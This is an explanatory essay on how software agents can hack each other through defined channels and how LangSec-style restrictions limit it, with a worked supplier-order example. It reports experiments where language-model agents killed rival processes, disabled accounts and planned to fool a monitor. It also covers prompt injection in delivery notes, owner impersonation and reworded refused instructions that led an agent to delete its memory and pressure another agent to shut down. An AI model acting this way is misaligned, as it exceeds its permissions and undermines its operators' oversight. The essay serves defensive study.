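# Direct hacking between software agents: why defined communication channels can be exploited, and how to restrict them

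## What direct hacking between agents means

In direct hacking, one software agent changes another agent's code, memory, goals, inputs or outputs, instead of influencing it through trade, argument or bargaining. An agent here is any program that chooses and carries out actions for someone, whether or not it uses a language model. Suppose a manufacturer's buying agent sends orders to a supplier's agent. Under the supplier's published format, an order consists of a part number, a quantity, a delivery date and a short note for the driver. The supplier's agent checks the stock, works out a price, books a van and records the sale in a database. A hostile buyer might be able to use an order to set the price or look at other customers' orders, even though nothing in the format allows either.

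The published format makes this a defined channel, meaning an interface that the owners intend agents to use, with a stated message format. Schroeder de Witt (2025) notes in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that modern agents often communicate through free-form protocols rather than rigidly defined interfaces, and that they also affect each other by changing a shared environment. The order format falls between rigid and free-form, with three rigid fields and one loose one.

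### Influence, deception and interference

Some of what the buying agent can do to the supplier's agent is ordinary business. It can order five thousand bearings at once, which uses up the supplier's stock and raises the price for the next customer. This is legitimate in the sense that the interface exists for placing orders, though competition law may not allow it. The buying agent can also deceive the supplier's agent. It can give false evidence of high demand by placing orders that it will cancel an hour later, or withhold evidence of its real demand by spreading its orders over several accounts, so that demand looks low.

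None of these cases changes the supplier's software. Its pricing routine runs as the owner wrote it, and any bad answer comes from bad facts. Direct interference begins when an order changes the routine or its own data from what the owner put there, for example by causing the supplier's program to overwrite its price list or send the van to a different address from the one on file.

Current language-model agents do all of this to each other, at least in the laboratory. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight seller agents had the same wholesale costs and each sought its own profit. When given a private back-channel, the agents agreed on price floors by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. No seller accessed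 another's software. In an experiment on deception, a listener agent chose routes based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. As the researchers raised that rate, the model Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Agents interfered with each other when Anthropic's researchers gave three copies of one model incompatible jobs on a shared machine. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. The agents disabled each other's user accounts and wrote scripts that found competing processes and killed them in a loop. One agent planned to deceive a rival's monitoring script by making its own server report the wrong language in a health check, so that the script would mistake it for the rival's server. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs finished in a truce, whereas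 most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. This is decent evidence that agents will interfere directly when they have the means. It has little bearing on defined channels, because the agents had administrator rights on the shared machine and didn't need to attack each other through messages.

### Goal co-option

The researcher David Manheim sorts the failures that arise between several optimising agents into five modes. In accidental steering, agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. In coordination failure, agents clash although their goals are compatible. In adversarial misalignment, an opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model of the world. In input spoofing and filtering, an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides evidence from it. In goal co-option, an opponent controls a system that the victim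 runs on or relies on, and can use that control to affect what the victim does.

Manheim gives three models of direct hacking. In one, the opponent changes the victim's reward function, the formula that scores outcomes and that the agent tries to maximise. A supplier's agent that used to maximise profit might now maximise the number of boxes shipped, and it would still negotiate competently, but towards the wrong goal. Manheim adds that the effects of a slight change may not be obvious until the system is in use. In another model, the opponent intercepts and alters the victim's output, so that, for example, the agent quotes 900 euros but the order book receives 90. In the third, the opponent alters data inputs, or scoring rules and labels that the victim stores externally, such as a table that marks past customers as reliable payers. Manheim's example is an attack on a common type of classifier,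 in which changing a limited number of training labels severely degraded its performance.

Altering data differs from input spoofing in where the falsehood enters. A spoofer produces false events, such as fake reviews or orders meant to be cancelled, and the victim's software records them accurately. An interceptor leaves the events alone and changes the record. Manheim notes that this can work where false events would be impossible to produce or easy to detect, and that it may leave fewer traces. The same access also lets an opponent watch, which does no damage in itself but helps with other attacks.

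Manheim's earlier definition of goal co-option was broader. In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, a forum draft from 2018, the term covers an agent that modifies the victim's reward function and also one that "manipulates variables absent from the victim's system model". One of the draft's examples is an attacker who uses a quirk in a goal function to make the victim optimise for something else. In the finished paper, Manheim moved that example to adversarial misalignment and kept goal co-option for cases where the opponent controls the victim's machinery. The narrower definition is probably more useful to a defender, because a supplier whose agent overvalues repeat customers needs to correct a badly chosen target rather than respond to a break-in. Still, the dropped phrase fits a crafted message rather well. The supplier's agent models a buyer as something that picks part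 numbers and quantities, and that model has no variable for what the agent's own software does with a delivery note of ten thousand characters.

Not everyone finds the category necessary. A commenter on Manheim's companion post, *Multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, thought input spoofing and goal co-option both looked like special cases of adversarial misalignment. This may be right in theory, since in each case the opponent exploits something the victim's model leaves out, but the remedies differ. A better model of buyers' behavior protects the supplier against clever buyers, but it doesn't help once a buyer can edit the reward function.

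The definition leaves open how the opponent got control. The body of Manheim's paper doesn't analyze message formats, but it does remark that an insecure computer system is a tempting weak point, which may take much less effort to exploit than fooling the agent that runs on it. Only the companion post connects direct hacking to messages. The post also lists direct hacking as a separate category, whereas the paper treats it as another name for goal co-option. Manheim takes his background in the post from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. Much of decision theory treats an agent and its environment as separate units joined by clearly defined inputs and outputs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) concerns agents that don't fit this picture because they are physical systems made of parts that something else can modify. Manheim writes that if one agent hacks the software that another runs on, many exploits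 are open to it, but this "can't easily happen with a defined channel". He adds in a parenthesis that it still does happen, because people keep building Turing-complete languages into communication interfaces "instead of doing #LangSec properly".

That sentence is an aside, with no example or argument, but it is the most important one in the post for anyone who has to secure an order interface.

### LangSec

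LangSec, short for language-theoretic security, treats the valid inputs of a program as a formal language, a set of messages defined by exact rules. Its proponents keep that language simple and have the program check each message in full before acting on any part of it. In 2005, Meredith Patterson built a defence along these lines against SQL injection, in which an attacker gets database commands into a field meant for data. She and Len Sassaman began to formalise the general idea in 2009, and the founding texts, whose co-authors included Sergey Bratus, Michael Locasto and Anna Shubina, came out at the end of 2011. They covered network protocols, security certificates and databases. Today's kind of agent did not exist then, but the starting point applies to agents fairly easily. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) starts from the fact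 that different people build the components of any large system, these components must accept each other's messages, and attackers target the interfaces.

The LANGSEC project's home page, *Language-theoretic Security*, presents the approach as the only path to trustworthy software that takes untrusted inputs. *CBCL* (2026) proposes a message language for agents and describes it as, to its authors' knowledge, the first agent protocol designed from the ground up on LangSec principles. If so, agent designers took more than fourteen years to design a protocol this way.

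### What happens to an order when it arrives

The supplier's program receives each order as a string of characters. Its input language is the set of all strings it accepts as valid, such as a line that gives part 4417, quantity 20, a date and the words "ring twice". A grammar is a finite set of rules that defines exactly which strings belong to a language. One rule of the order grammar might be that a quantity consists of one to four digits, which excludes "twenty" and "-20".

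The parser is the code that turns the raw string into a structure the program can use, so that the pricing routine receives the number 20 rather than the characters "2" and "0". The part of the parser that decides whether the string belongs to the input language is the recogniser, which should reject the order for "twenty". Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, stress that every parser is also a recogniser and therefore critical to security. They complained that programmers mostly wrote these parts by hand, which introduced security holes and sometimes produced a recogniser that accepted more strings than the protocol allows. The supplier's real input language is whatever its code accepts, so it can differ from the format published on the supplier's website.

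Formats also differ in how much they can express. A language is Turing-complete if it can express any computation, given enough time and memory. The order format is far from Turing-complete, but adding one convenient feature could change that. Suppose the supplier lets buyers attach a discount formula, and a formula can repeat steps and store intermediate results without limit. A buyer can then send a program where the supplier expected a request for a price. According to Sassaman and colleagues, SQL, the standard language for querying databases, became Turing-complete when it gained a clause for recursive queries, which can refer to their own results.

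An attacker can also make a program do things its designers never meant to allow. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) defines an exploit as a sequence of crafted inputs that reliably makes the target perform a computation that people thought it could not perform. Its simplest example is the buffer overflow. Suppose the supplier's program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for the delivery note and copies the note there without checking its length. A note that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory, including the stored address that tells the program where to continue when the current function finishes. The program then jumps to whatever address the note has put there. Bratus and colleagues point out that the supplier's own code both copies the data and makes the jump, while the order only supplies the values.

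An agent built on a large language model can be hacked without a memory error. A large language model is a neural network that learns from large quantities of text to generate, interpret and reason over language and code. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes agents built on such models as also able to plan steps and call external tools. Prompt injection is text supplied as data that the model follows as an instruction. For example, the supplier might use such an agent to read delivery notes and book the vans. A buyer who writes in the note that the staff discount applies to this order may get the discount, if the model can reach the price tool.

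Deception and interference are hard to separate in this case, because a false statement and an unauthorised command arrive in the same field and in the same English. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish them. In its framework, the same action by an agent can be proper or a violation, depending on whose instruction led to it and what objective it serves. A 40% discount is proper if the instruction came from the sales manager and a violation if it came from the driver's note. One of the properties the paper requires of a secure agent is source authorisation, which means that the agent executes commands only from authenticated sources. By that test, a note that lies about the width of the buyer's gate is deception, and a note that gets the model to change a price is direct hacking, even though the supplier's program is unchanged.

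### How narrow a channel is

The overlong note and the injected discount both arrive in an ordinary order form. They suggest that a tight specification isn't enough to restrict a channel, because what a sender can do through it also depends on what the receiver's code does with the message. For example, two suppliers might publish identical formats, but one prints the delivery note on a label while the other passes it to a language model that can edit the price list. A buyer has far more power over the second supplier, and nobody could learn this from the format.

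Bratus and colleagues recall a case in which people's expectations did not keep up with changes in the receiver. When email was text-only, a hoax called Good Times warned that reading a certain message would cause harm. People who understood computers were right to laugh at it, because plain text could not hijack a mail program. Within a few years, mail programs were handling HTML and attachments with executable code, and the same experts were seriously advising their relatives not to open messages from strangers.

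Sassaman and colleagues define a software system's security by which computations can and cannot occur in it under all possible inputs. This standard is demanding because those inputs include every message that no honest agent would send. The researchers also concede that a provably correct parser would greatly reduce what an attacker can reach but would not make the system behind it unexploitable. A parser also inspects only incoming messages, so agents that share memory or run code borrowed from each other can be attacked in ways that bypass it.

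## Listing every way one agent can change another

Agents can affect each other without sending a message, so the supplier can't secure its side by studying the order format alone. It first needs to list every way one agent could change another, including ways nobody intended as channels.

For each pair of agents, the supplier lists what the two share. They may run in the same process, and so use the same memory, or in the same interpreter (the program that executes code in a language such as Python). They may use the same files, databases or code libraries (packages of ready-made routines). They may also call the same tools, such as a courier's booking system, or hold the same credentials (passwords and access keys). Many language-model agents keep notes on past dealings, and two agents may consult the same notes.

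Next to each shared item, the supplier records what the first agent can write there that the second reads or runs, whether a millisecond or a year later. Reading and running need separate entries because a false price list gives the second agent a wrong price, while a pricing script can make it do whatever the script contains. Text that reaches a language model also needs its own entry, because the model may follow instructions planted in the text (prompt injection).

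Each pair of agents needs two lists, one for each direction. Five agents make ten pairs, so they need twenty lists, which is tedious but possible. Outside customers can usually share one list, provided that it covers what the worst customer could do.

The supplier also has to follow chains of agents. Suppose the buying agent can write a delivery note, a van-booking agent reads the note, and the van-booking agent can edit the price list. The buying agent may then be able to change prices without having access to the price list. The supplier can find such cases by drawing an arrow from each agent to every agent it can write to, then treating anything with a path to the pricing routine as possibly able to change prices. This overestimates the danger, since some step in the chain may block the attack. Overestimating is better than underestimating at this stage, because the supplier can remove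 harmless entries later but won't examine any that were left off the list.

### Tierra

The method is easier to follow in a system small enough to list completely. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built to study evolution among programs. Its memory could hold about 60,000 instructions. Ray put in one 80-instruction program that found its own beginning and end, reserved a block of memory of that size, copied itself there one instruction at a time and began again. The simulator introduced random errors, so some copies differed from the original.

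Each program could write only to its own block and to the block it had reserved for its offspring, but it could read and execute any other program's code. A list that covered only which programs could write to each other's memory would have been empty.

Parasites nevertheless tended to appear within the first few million executed instructions. Ray traces one to a single changed bit in instruction 42, which turned the pattern marking the start of the copying routine into the one marking the end of the program. The program then calculated its own length as 45 instructions and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. The offspring could not reproduce alone. But Tierran programs called a routine by searching the surrounding memory for a matching pattern, generally within 200 to 400 instructions, and the nearest match could lie inside an 80-instruction neighbour. The short program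 copied itself by running its neighbour's copying routine.

The parasites did not harm the hosts directly but did compete with them. Some programs of 79 instructions were resistant, and 45-instruction parasites placed among them soon died out. Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally got past this resistance. Ray tested fifteen variants of that length against one resistant host, and only one could persist alongside it.

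Programs that Ray calls hyper-parasites evolved next. One of them was 80 instructions long and differed from the original program in 19 of them. When a parasite ran this program's copying routine, the routine jumped into the hyper-parasite's reproductive loop instead of handing control back. It also loaded the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's registers, which hold the values a processor is working on. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. After the hyper-parasites had driven the parasites to extinction, 61-instruction variants evolved that could reproduce only next to their own kind, because they passed control from one to the next. Cheaters as short as 27 instructions settled between them and captured control as it was passed.

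The parasite's own processor changed the parasite's memory while running code borrowed from the hyper-parasite, which never wrote to that memory itself. The program at risk was therefore the one that borrowed the code. If the supplier's agent loads a price-calculation library that a customer maintains, the supplier is exposed in the same way, however well it protects its own files. Programs commonly find libraries by name, much as the parasite found code by pattern, so the list should include everyone who can publish under a name the agent looks up.

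Ray told *Messenger*, a University of Delaware magazine, that he "had no idea" Tierra would produce all these types. Random errors in very short programs were enough to expose the opening, which is a good reason not to rely on attackers overlooking one. We can't tell from Tierra how often anyone would exploit such an opening in commercial software, where a random change nearly always breaks the program.

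### Cheating in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the repeated version famous with tournaments between computer programs, and anyone can run new tournaments with Axelrod-Python, a Python library named after him. The library includes over 230 strategies, according to its *Axelrod Documentation*.

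The defined channel in this game is narrow, since each player sends only one of two moves per round. But all the players are objects in a single Python interpreter, and the library passes each player the opponent object itself. Python normally lets any code with a reference to an object change that object's attributes.

Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.mindcontrol* contains three players that use this opening. Mind Controller replaces its opponent's strategy with a function that always cooperates, and then defects. Mind Warper does the same but also intercepts and ignores attempts to replace its own strategy. Mind Bender writes the new strategy straight into the internal dictionary where Python stores the opponent's attributes, so the code that Mind Warper uses to intercept changes never runs. For a price list, too, the supplier should name the thing that could change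 and then look for every way of writing to it, including the database console and the backup that someone restores after a crash.

Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.darwin* describes a player called Darwin that cheats by recording what the best response in each round would have been and playing it when the same round comes up again. All copies of Darwin share one record, which persists across opponents and tournaments, so one opponent's moves can change how Darwin plays against another. A supplier's agent that keeps a single file of lessons from all its customers has the same weakness.

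The library keeps such players out of ordinary tournaments by labelling them. According to Axelrod-Python's *Classification of strategies*, a player fails the check for obeying Axelrod's rules if it is labelled as inspecting source code, manipulating source code or manipulating state. The main list of strategies, from which users can build a full tournament, contains only players that obey the rules. The cheaters are in a separate list, according to Axelrod-Python's *Access collections of strategies*. The project's *Standard Tournaments* (2015) presents results without the cheaters, with them, and for the cheaters alone.

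This works because contributors declare when their strategies cheat. The check looks first at labels in the strategy's own code, and a running player may change its own labels. The supplier can't expect a hostile buyer to label itself honestly.

### Running code and reading it

Other cheating players try to find out the opponent's next move before choosing their own. Geller, for example, plays the same move it finds the opponent is about to play. In Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.geller*, it finds that move with one call to an inspection function. Running another agent's code is a tempting way to predict it, particularly when the code is too complicated to understand by reading.

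It also gives the other agent a way to attack. Suppose a player calls its opponent's strategy function to find out the opponent's next move, and the opponent is Mind Controller. That function contains the line that overwrites the other player, so calling it carries out the attack. In general, code that an agent runs can use whatever the agent has left accessible to it, such as the agent's memory, files and credentials. Isolating the code reduces what it can access, but someone first has to know that the agent is running it.

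The prediction may also be wrong. When another player inspects them, Geller returns a random move and Mind Reader (in Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.mindreader*) always returns "defect". Darwin allows only the normal playing function to call its strategy, and according to Axelrod-Python, it also checks whether its opponent is using simulated matches. A supplier that test-runs a customer's script before using it faces the same problem, because the script may behave well only during the test.

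Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) shows that agents can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma just by reading each other's programs. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program as input. A program can compare that text with its own, cooperate if the two are identical, and defect otherwise. When both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting a different one because the opponent would then defect. Neither program executes the other, so a hostile instruction in the text can only make the comparison fail.

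However, the comparison is very crude. Two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one has an extra space. A reader that can recognise equivalent programs has to interpret their text, and the more it interprets, the more a crafted text can influence what it does. At the extreme, a language model asked for an opinion on a script may obey a comment inside it, even though it never executes the script. The supplier's list should therefore record what the reader does with the text, not just that it reads it. If the supplier compares a customer's discount formula, character by character, with ten formulas it has already approved, it is only reading, but if it evaluates the formula to calculate a price, it is running the customer's code.

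### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, including Manheim, 2026) studied live language-model agents that had email accounts, unlike the players in Tierra and the Axelrod library. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to break them.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools, scheduled tasks and messaging. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) with 20 gigabytes of storage. They communicated with people and each other by email and on the chat service Discord. They also had unrestricted access to a shell, so they could run any command on their machines.

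Nominally, the agents shared very little besides the chat. But each agent's personality, operating instructions and long-term memory were text files on its own machine, and the agent could edit all of them. The framework included the instruction files in the model's context at every turn, so anyone who could persuade an agent to change those files had indirect write access to its instructions. A list of the ways one agent can change another should therefore cover what each agent can write to itself, as well as what outsiders can write directly.

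A researcher demonstrated this by taking the display name of the owner of an agent called Ash. In a channel where the two had already talked, Ash noticed that the account number had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. Ash followed the researcher's instructions to delete its memory, tool settings and character files, change its own name and give the researcher administrator access.

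Another researcher got Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to the document in Ash's memory file. The document was on a public website where the researcher could edit it, and he later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash refused to act on these additions about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It removed people from the server and sent another agent, Flux, manipulative emails meant to get it to shut down. Ash also gave the link to a third agent, Jarvis, without being asked, so the researcher's influence could spread along a path he had not set up.

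Agents also changed each other's practices without any attack. Doug had learned to download research papers, and a researcher asked it to teach Mira, whose machine had a different setup. Doug's first commands failed there, but after troubleshooting, Mira got a download to work. Doug also posted the script it used to configure its browser. Another time, Doug warned Mira that a researcher's requests to move files looked like manipulation. Mira had complied with the requests, but said it would stop. The researchers could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so the change may have ended with the conversation. An unsafe habit could spread the same way, and whether it lasts depends on which file, if any, the receiving agent writes it to.

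Some requests caused permanent changes that nobody had asked for. A researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages, and they did so for about an hour. During that time, Flux set up a scheduled task to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. Doug and Mira each agreed to remember all their conversations with a researcher and created a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the email server stopped working properly after the tenth. Storage also belongs on the list, because a sender can change what an agent is able to do by filling it.

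The agents withstood other attempts. A researcher used encoded text, an image and fake configuration commands to try to get one agent to broadcast hidden instructions to others, and it refused each time. Jarvis declined to alter stored emails directly, although it shared storage with the email server and, as the researcher pointed out, had the technical means. That storage still belongs on the list, because a different model, or Jarvis given a differently worded request, might alter the emails.

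These cases help show what belongs on the list, but they are poor evidence of how often attacks succeed. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that vulnerabilities exist, did not estimate failure rates and left some unsuccessful attempts undocumented. They also went against OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against giving untrusted people direct access to channels such as Discord. Most of the attackers were human, but a chat message has much the same effect on the receiving model whether it comes from a person or a program.

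### The list for the order example

Suppose the supplier's agent runs on the supplier's own server. It uses a language model to read delivery notes, books vans through a courier's website, and keeps a file of remarks about each customer. The list for what a buying agent can do to it might look like this:

| Shared item | What the buying agent can write | What the supplier's side later does with it |
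|---|---|---|
| Process and memory | Nothing directly, but every order enters the supplier's memory | The parser copies each field, including an overlong note |
| Interpreter | A discount formula, if the supplier accepts them | The pricing routine runs the formula |
| Files and databases | The order record, with the customer's name and the note | The pricing routine, the sales report and the invoice program read it |
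| Code libraries | A change to an open-source order library that both companies use | The supplier's agent runs the next version |
| Tools | A new address or time on the courier's website | The supplier's agent reads the booking back and sends the van |
| Credentials | Anything that the customer's access key permits, under that customer's name | The supplier's agent treats the request as genuine |
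| Stored notes | A sentence that the model may copy into the customer file | The model reads the sentence again with every later order |

People often forget that the supplier needs a second list, covering the ways its own agent can change the buying agent. The supplier's agent sends confirmations, price lists and perhaps a small program for placing orders, and the buying agent reads or runs them. A hostile buyer who takes over the supplier's agent could use these to reach every other customer.

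Fields that nobody thinks of as content, such as a customer name, a file name or an email subject line, are also easy to miss. They may pass through several programs, and Ash lost its memory because of a display name. Programs that read data long after it arrives are easy to miss too. The order parser may handle a strange delivery note correctly, while the program that prints the monthly report, written by someone else, does not. Error logs are a common example, because an order that the supplier rejects may still end up in a log that another agent reads to find out what went wrong.

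A link needs two entries in the list, one for the link and one for whoever can edit the page behind it. If a delivery note links to a map of the site, the buyer can replace the map after the supplier has checked it.

Some shared items don't appear in any design document. In 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through shared software that nobody had listed as a channel. The list also goes out of date, since agents can install packages, save links and schedule tasks, as Flux did. The supplier will get a more accurate list by checking what each account on its server can open than by asking the designers what they intended. Repeating the check whenever an agent gains a tool helps keep the list accurate.

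## Working out how much computation a message can cause

The list shows what a buyer can write and which of the supplier's programs will read it, but not how much the buyer can make those programs do. An order that only selects a part number is much less dangerous than one that contains a formula with loops, even if the same program reads both.

In LangSec, a message controls its receiver much as a program controls an interpreter. Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”*, argue that every input is a program, because reading it changes the state of the code, the memory and the processor. Suppose the supplier's parser is about to read a quantity of one to four digits. The character "2" moves it from the state of having no digits to the state of having one. The character "0" then moves it to the two-digit state, and a comma ends the field. A letter moves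 it to a state in which it rejects the order. The buyer chooses the characters and therefore the path through these states, but there are too few states for the buyer to achieve much.

The supplier thinks of its own code as the program and the orders as data. Dullien points out in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) that an attacker can instead think of the orders as the program and the supplier's code as data. Each side regards the part it controls as the program, and there is no mathematical difference between the two views.

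In some formats, the data is very close to being an ordinary program. When Linux loads a program, it follows entries in the file that tell it how to adjust memory addresses. Bratus and colleagues report that these entries alone are Turing-complete, even when they are well-formed. Bratus and Smith (2017), in *Stopping 0-Days with Formal Languages!*, conclude that validating an input means judging what effect it will have on the code. This is much harder than checking that a date is in the right format.

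### The Chomsky hierarchy

The linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into classes by how much they can express. Each class has a matching type of machine that can recognise its languages, and the machines differ mainly in their memory. The order format can illustrate every class if the supplier keeps adding features to it.

In its basic form, the order has a part number, a quantity, a date and a note that runs to the end of the line. This format is a regular language, so a finite-state machine can recognise it with a fixed number of states and no other memory, however long the note is. Bratus and colleagues favour such formats partly because the recogniser never has to reserve extra memory for the message, a step programmers often get wrong.

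Suppose buyers now want to specify the packing, with bearings in boxes, boxes in crates and crates in larger crates. The supplier could use brackets, as in "(crate (box 4417 4417) (box 4417))". A finite-state machine can't check that every bracket closes, because it would need a separate state for each depth of nesting and the depth has no limit. A machine with a stack, called a pushdown automaton, can do this by adding a marker to the stack at each opening bracket, removing one at each closing bracket, and accepting the order if the stack is empty at the end. If it never has to guess its next step, the language it accepts is deterministic context-free. JSON, a common format for exchanging data on the web, has the same kind of nesting.

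Next, suppose the driver has to unload in the reverse of the loading order, and the format lists all the items forwards and then backwards, with nothing in between. A stack machine could store the first half and compare it with the second, but it reads from left to right and has to guess where the first half ends. This language is context-free but not deterministic. If the supplier puts a slash between the halves, the machine no longer has to guess and the language becomes deterministic.

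A grammar may also allow two readings of the same message. Sassaman and colleagues give the example of nested conditions in programming languages. In the instruction "if urgent then if heavy then van else courier", the "else" could belong to either "if". Two programs could both follow the grammar and still handle a light, urgent order differently.

The supplier might also put the note's length in front of it, as in "10 ring twice". The parser then reads that many characters as the note. Sassaman and colleagues classify a grammar as at least context-sensitive if the value of one element affects the structure of another part of the message. Most network protocols meet this condition because they contain length fields. The machine that matches context-sensitive grammars is a linear bounded automaton, which can move back and forth over the message and has memory proportional to the message's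 length.

If no note can exceed 200 characters, the language is regular after all, because a finite-state machine with a few hundred states can count the characters. Length fields still cause trouble in practice. Bratus and colleagues single out formats with several length fields that must agree across the whole message. A program may reserve memory according to one field and copy data according to another.

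Unrestricted grammars are at the top of the hierarchy, and recognising their languages requires a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Suppose an order may contain a discount formula with loops, and is valid if the formula eventually produces a price. A Turing machine can run the formula and accept the order when it finishes. If the formula never finishes, the machine keeps running and never rejects the order. The formula's text may be easy to parse, since it contains only numbers, brackets and a few commands, but the format is at the top of the hierarchy because an order's validity depends on what the formula does. Formats can also become this powerful as people extend them. According to Sassaman and colleagues, HTML5 combined with its style sheets is Turing-complete, whereas HTML4 was not.

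A recogniser from a lower class can't fully check a language from a higher one. Several tools that protect databases from injected commands model the acceptable queries with a finite-state machine. The developers of one such tool wrote that in practice they found no nesting that would make this model inaccurate. Sassaman and colleagues later found four such cases, including balanced brackets, in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database.

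A recogniser can also be more powerful than the language needs, which gives an attacker more computing power to exploit if something goes wrong. Sassaman and colleagues therefore treat computational power as a privilege, like access to a file, and advise designers to grant as little as possible, under the slogan "Starve the Turing beast". Bratus and colleagues recommend regular languages, or deterministic context-free ones where messages have to nest.

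The hierarchy is only a rough scale. Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, in *Seventy Years of Parsing* (2026), describe far more classes than students normally learn about and place some real data formats among them.

### Why no checker can judge every program

Suppose the supplier accepts discount formulas in a Turing-complete language and wants to reject any that would ever change the price list. No checker can give an answer for every formula and never be wrong.

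To see why, take any program, P, and write an order whose formula first runs P in a closed-off area, where P can't touch the price list, and then changes the price list. The formula makes that change if P finishes and never reaches it if P runs forever, so a checker that determines whether the order changes the price list also determines whether P finishes. This would work for every P, so the checker could solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

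That problem has no general solution, which follows from work Alan Turing published in 1936. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program finishes on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program finishes when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if H outputs that D finishes, and stops if H outputs that D doesn't finish. H is wrong in both cases, so H can't exist.

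Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. Bratus and colleagues give the example of whether a program always computes the square of the number it receives. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether a formula is shorter than 100 characters or contains a loop command, which the supplier can easily check.

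One option for the supplier is to use a checker that rejects some harmless formulas along with the harmful ones. For example, if the checker rejects every formula that contains a loop, all the remaining formulas finish, and it can work out what each of them does. Some buyers will have to rewrite formulas with harmless loops, which is probably a minor inconvenience.

The supplier can also limit the running time. There is no general way to tell whether a formula will ever change the price list, but the supplier can check whether it does so within 1,000 steps by running it that long on a copy of the list. *CBCL*, the message language for agents mentioned earlier, uses a similar limit. Its evaluator lowers a counter at every step and stops with no result when the counter reaches zero.

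The halting problem rules out a method that works for all programs, but the supplier may still be able to prove that a particular formula is safe. For example, the supplier could examine ten formulas carefully and accept only those.

Finally, the supplier can watch a formula while it runs instead of predicting what it will do. Sassaman and colleagues cite Schneider's work on monitors that end an execution as soon as it breaks a rule. Such monitors can enforce rules such as "never write to the price list", which a formula breaks at a definite moment, but not rules such as "confirm every order eventually", because the confirmation could always come later.

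Partial checks can be useful. For example, a checker that rejects every loop is partial but safe. Sassaman and colleagues write that undecidable problems don't allow an "80/20" engineering solution, meaning one that gets most of the benefit for a fraction of the effort. This goes too far if it means that partial checks are useless. Their claim is more convincing for checkers that look for known signs of an attack and let everything else through, because these miss any attack their programmers didn't think of.

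A file in Python's pickle format is a list of instructions that a small virtual machine runs to rebuild stored data. People often use pickle files to share machine-learning models, and some sites scan them for malicious instructions. In an abstract published by LangSec (2026), Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas report 14 new discrepancies between the modules that Python itself provides for handling these files. Attackers could use four of them to get past scanners like those on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The scanners failed because they parsed the instructions incorrectly, not because of the halting problem, so in practice ordinary mistakes may defeat a scanner long before any theoretical limit does.

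### Weird machines

A buyer can sometimes get more computing power than the message format provides by sending a message that puts the supplier's program into a state its designers didn't plan for. Security researchers call the result a weird machine. According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, the term first referred to finding a machine inside the target and programming it through crafted inputs. Communications of the ACM describes the idea as a shift from explaining exploits as a programmer's error to explaining them as a property of the target.

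Dullien defines the term exactly, starting with the machine that the developers meant to build. The supplier's intended machine might be waiting for an order, have stored one order, or have stored two. The software imitates this machine on a general-purpose computer, whose memory can hold vastly more patterns than the intended machine has states. Some of these patterns represent an intended state. Others occur briefly between one intended state and the next, for example when the program has copied half an order and is certain to copy the rest. Dullien calls these transitory states, and he calls everything else a weird state. Programming mistakes are probably the most common cause of weird states, but faulty hardware or a damaged copy of the program can also cause them.

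In a weird state, the program still runs its routines for adding orders, deleting them and looking up customers, but on memory they weren't designed to handle. The routine that deletes an order might now delete a price. Every new message triggers one of the routines, so an attacker can use messages as instructions. Dullien calls the resulting computing device a weird machine, and defines an exploit as a program for this device that violates one of the system's security properties. Attackers have to discover what the instructions do, because nobody designed them as instructions. At the start, neither the attacker nor the defender knows how powerful the machine is.

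Dullien compares two implementations of the same small program to show that this power depends on how programmers build the software. The program stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with its own password. Anyone who sends a correct password receives the secret, and the program then deletes the pair. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so about 4.3 billion are possible. The security requirement is that an attacker can't do better than guessing. Dullien then gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage by letting them pause the program at any moment, flip one bit of memory anywhere outside seven protected cells, and let the program continue.

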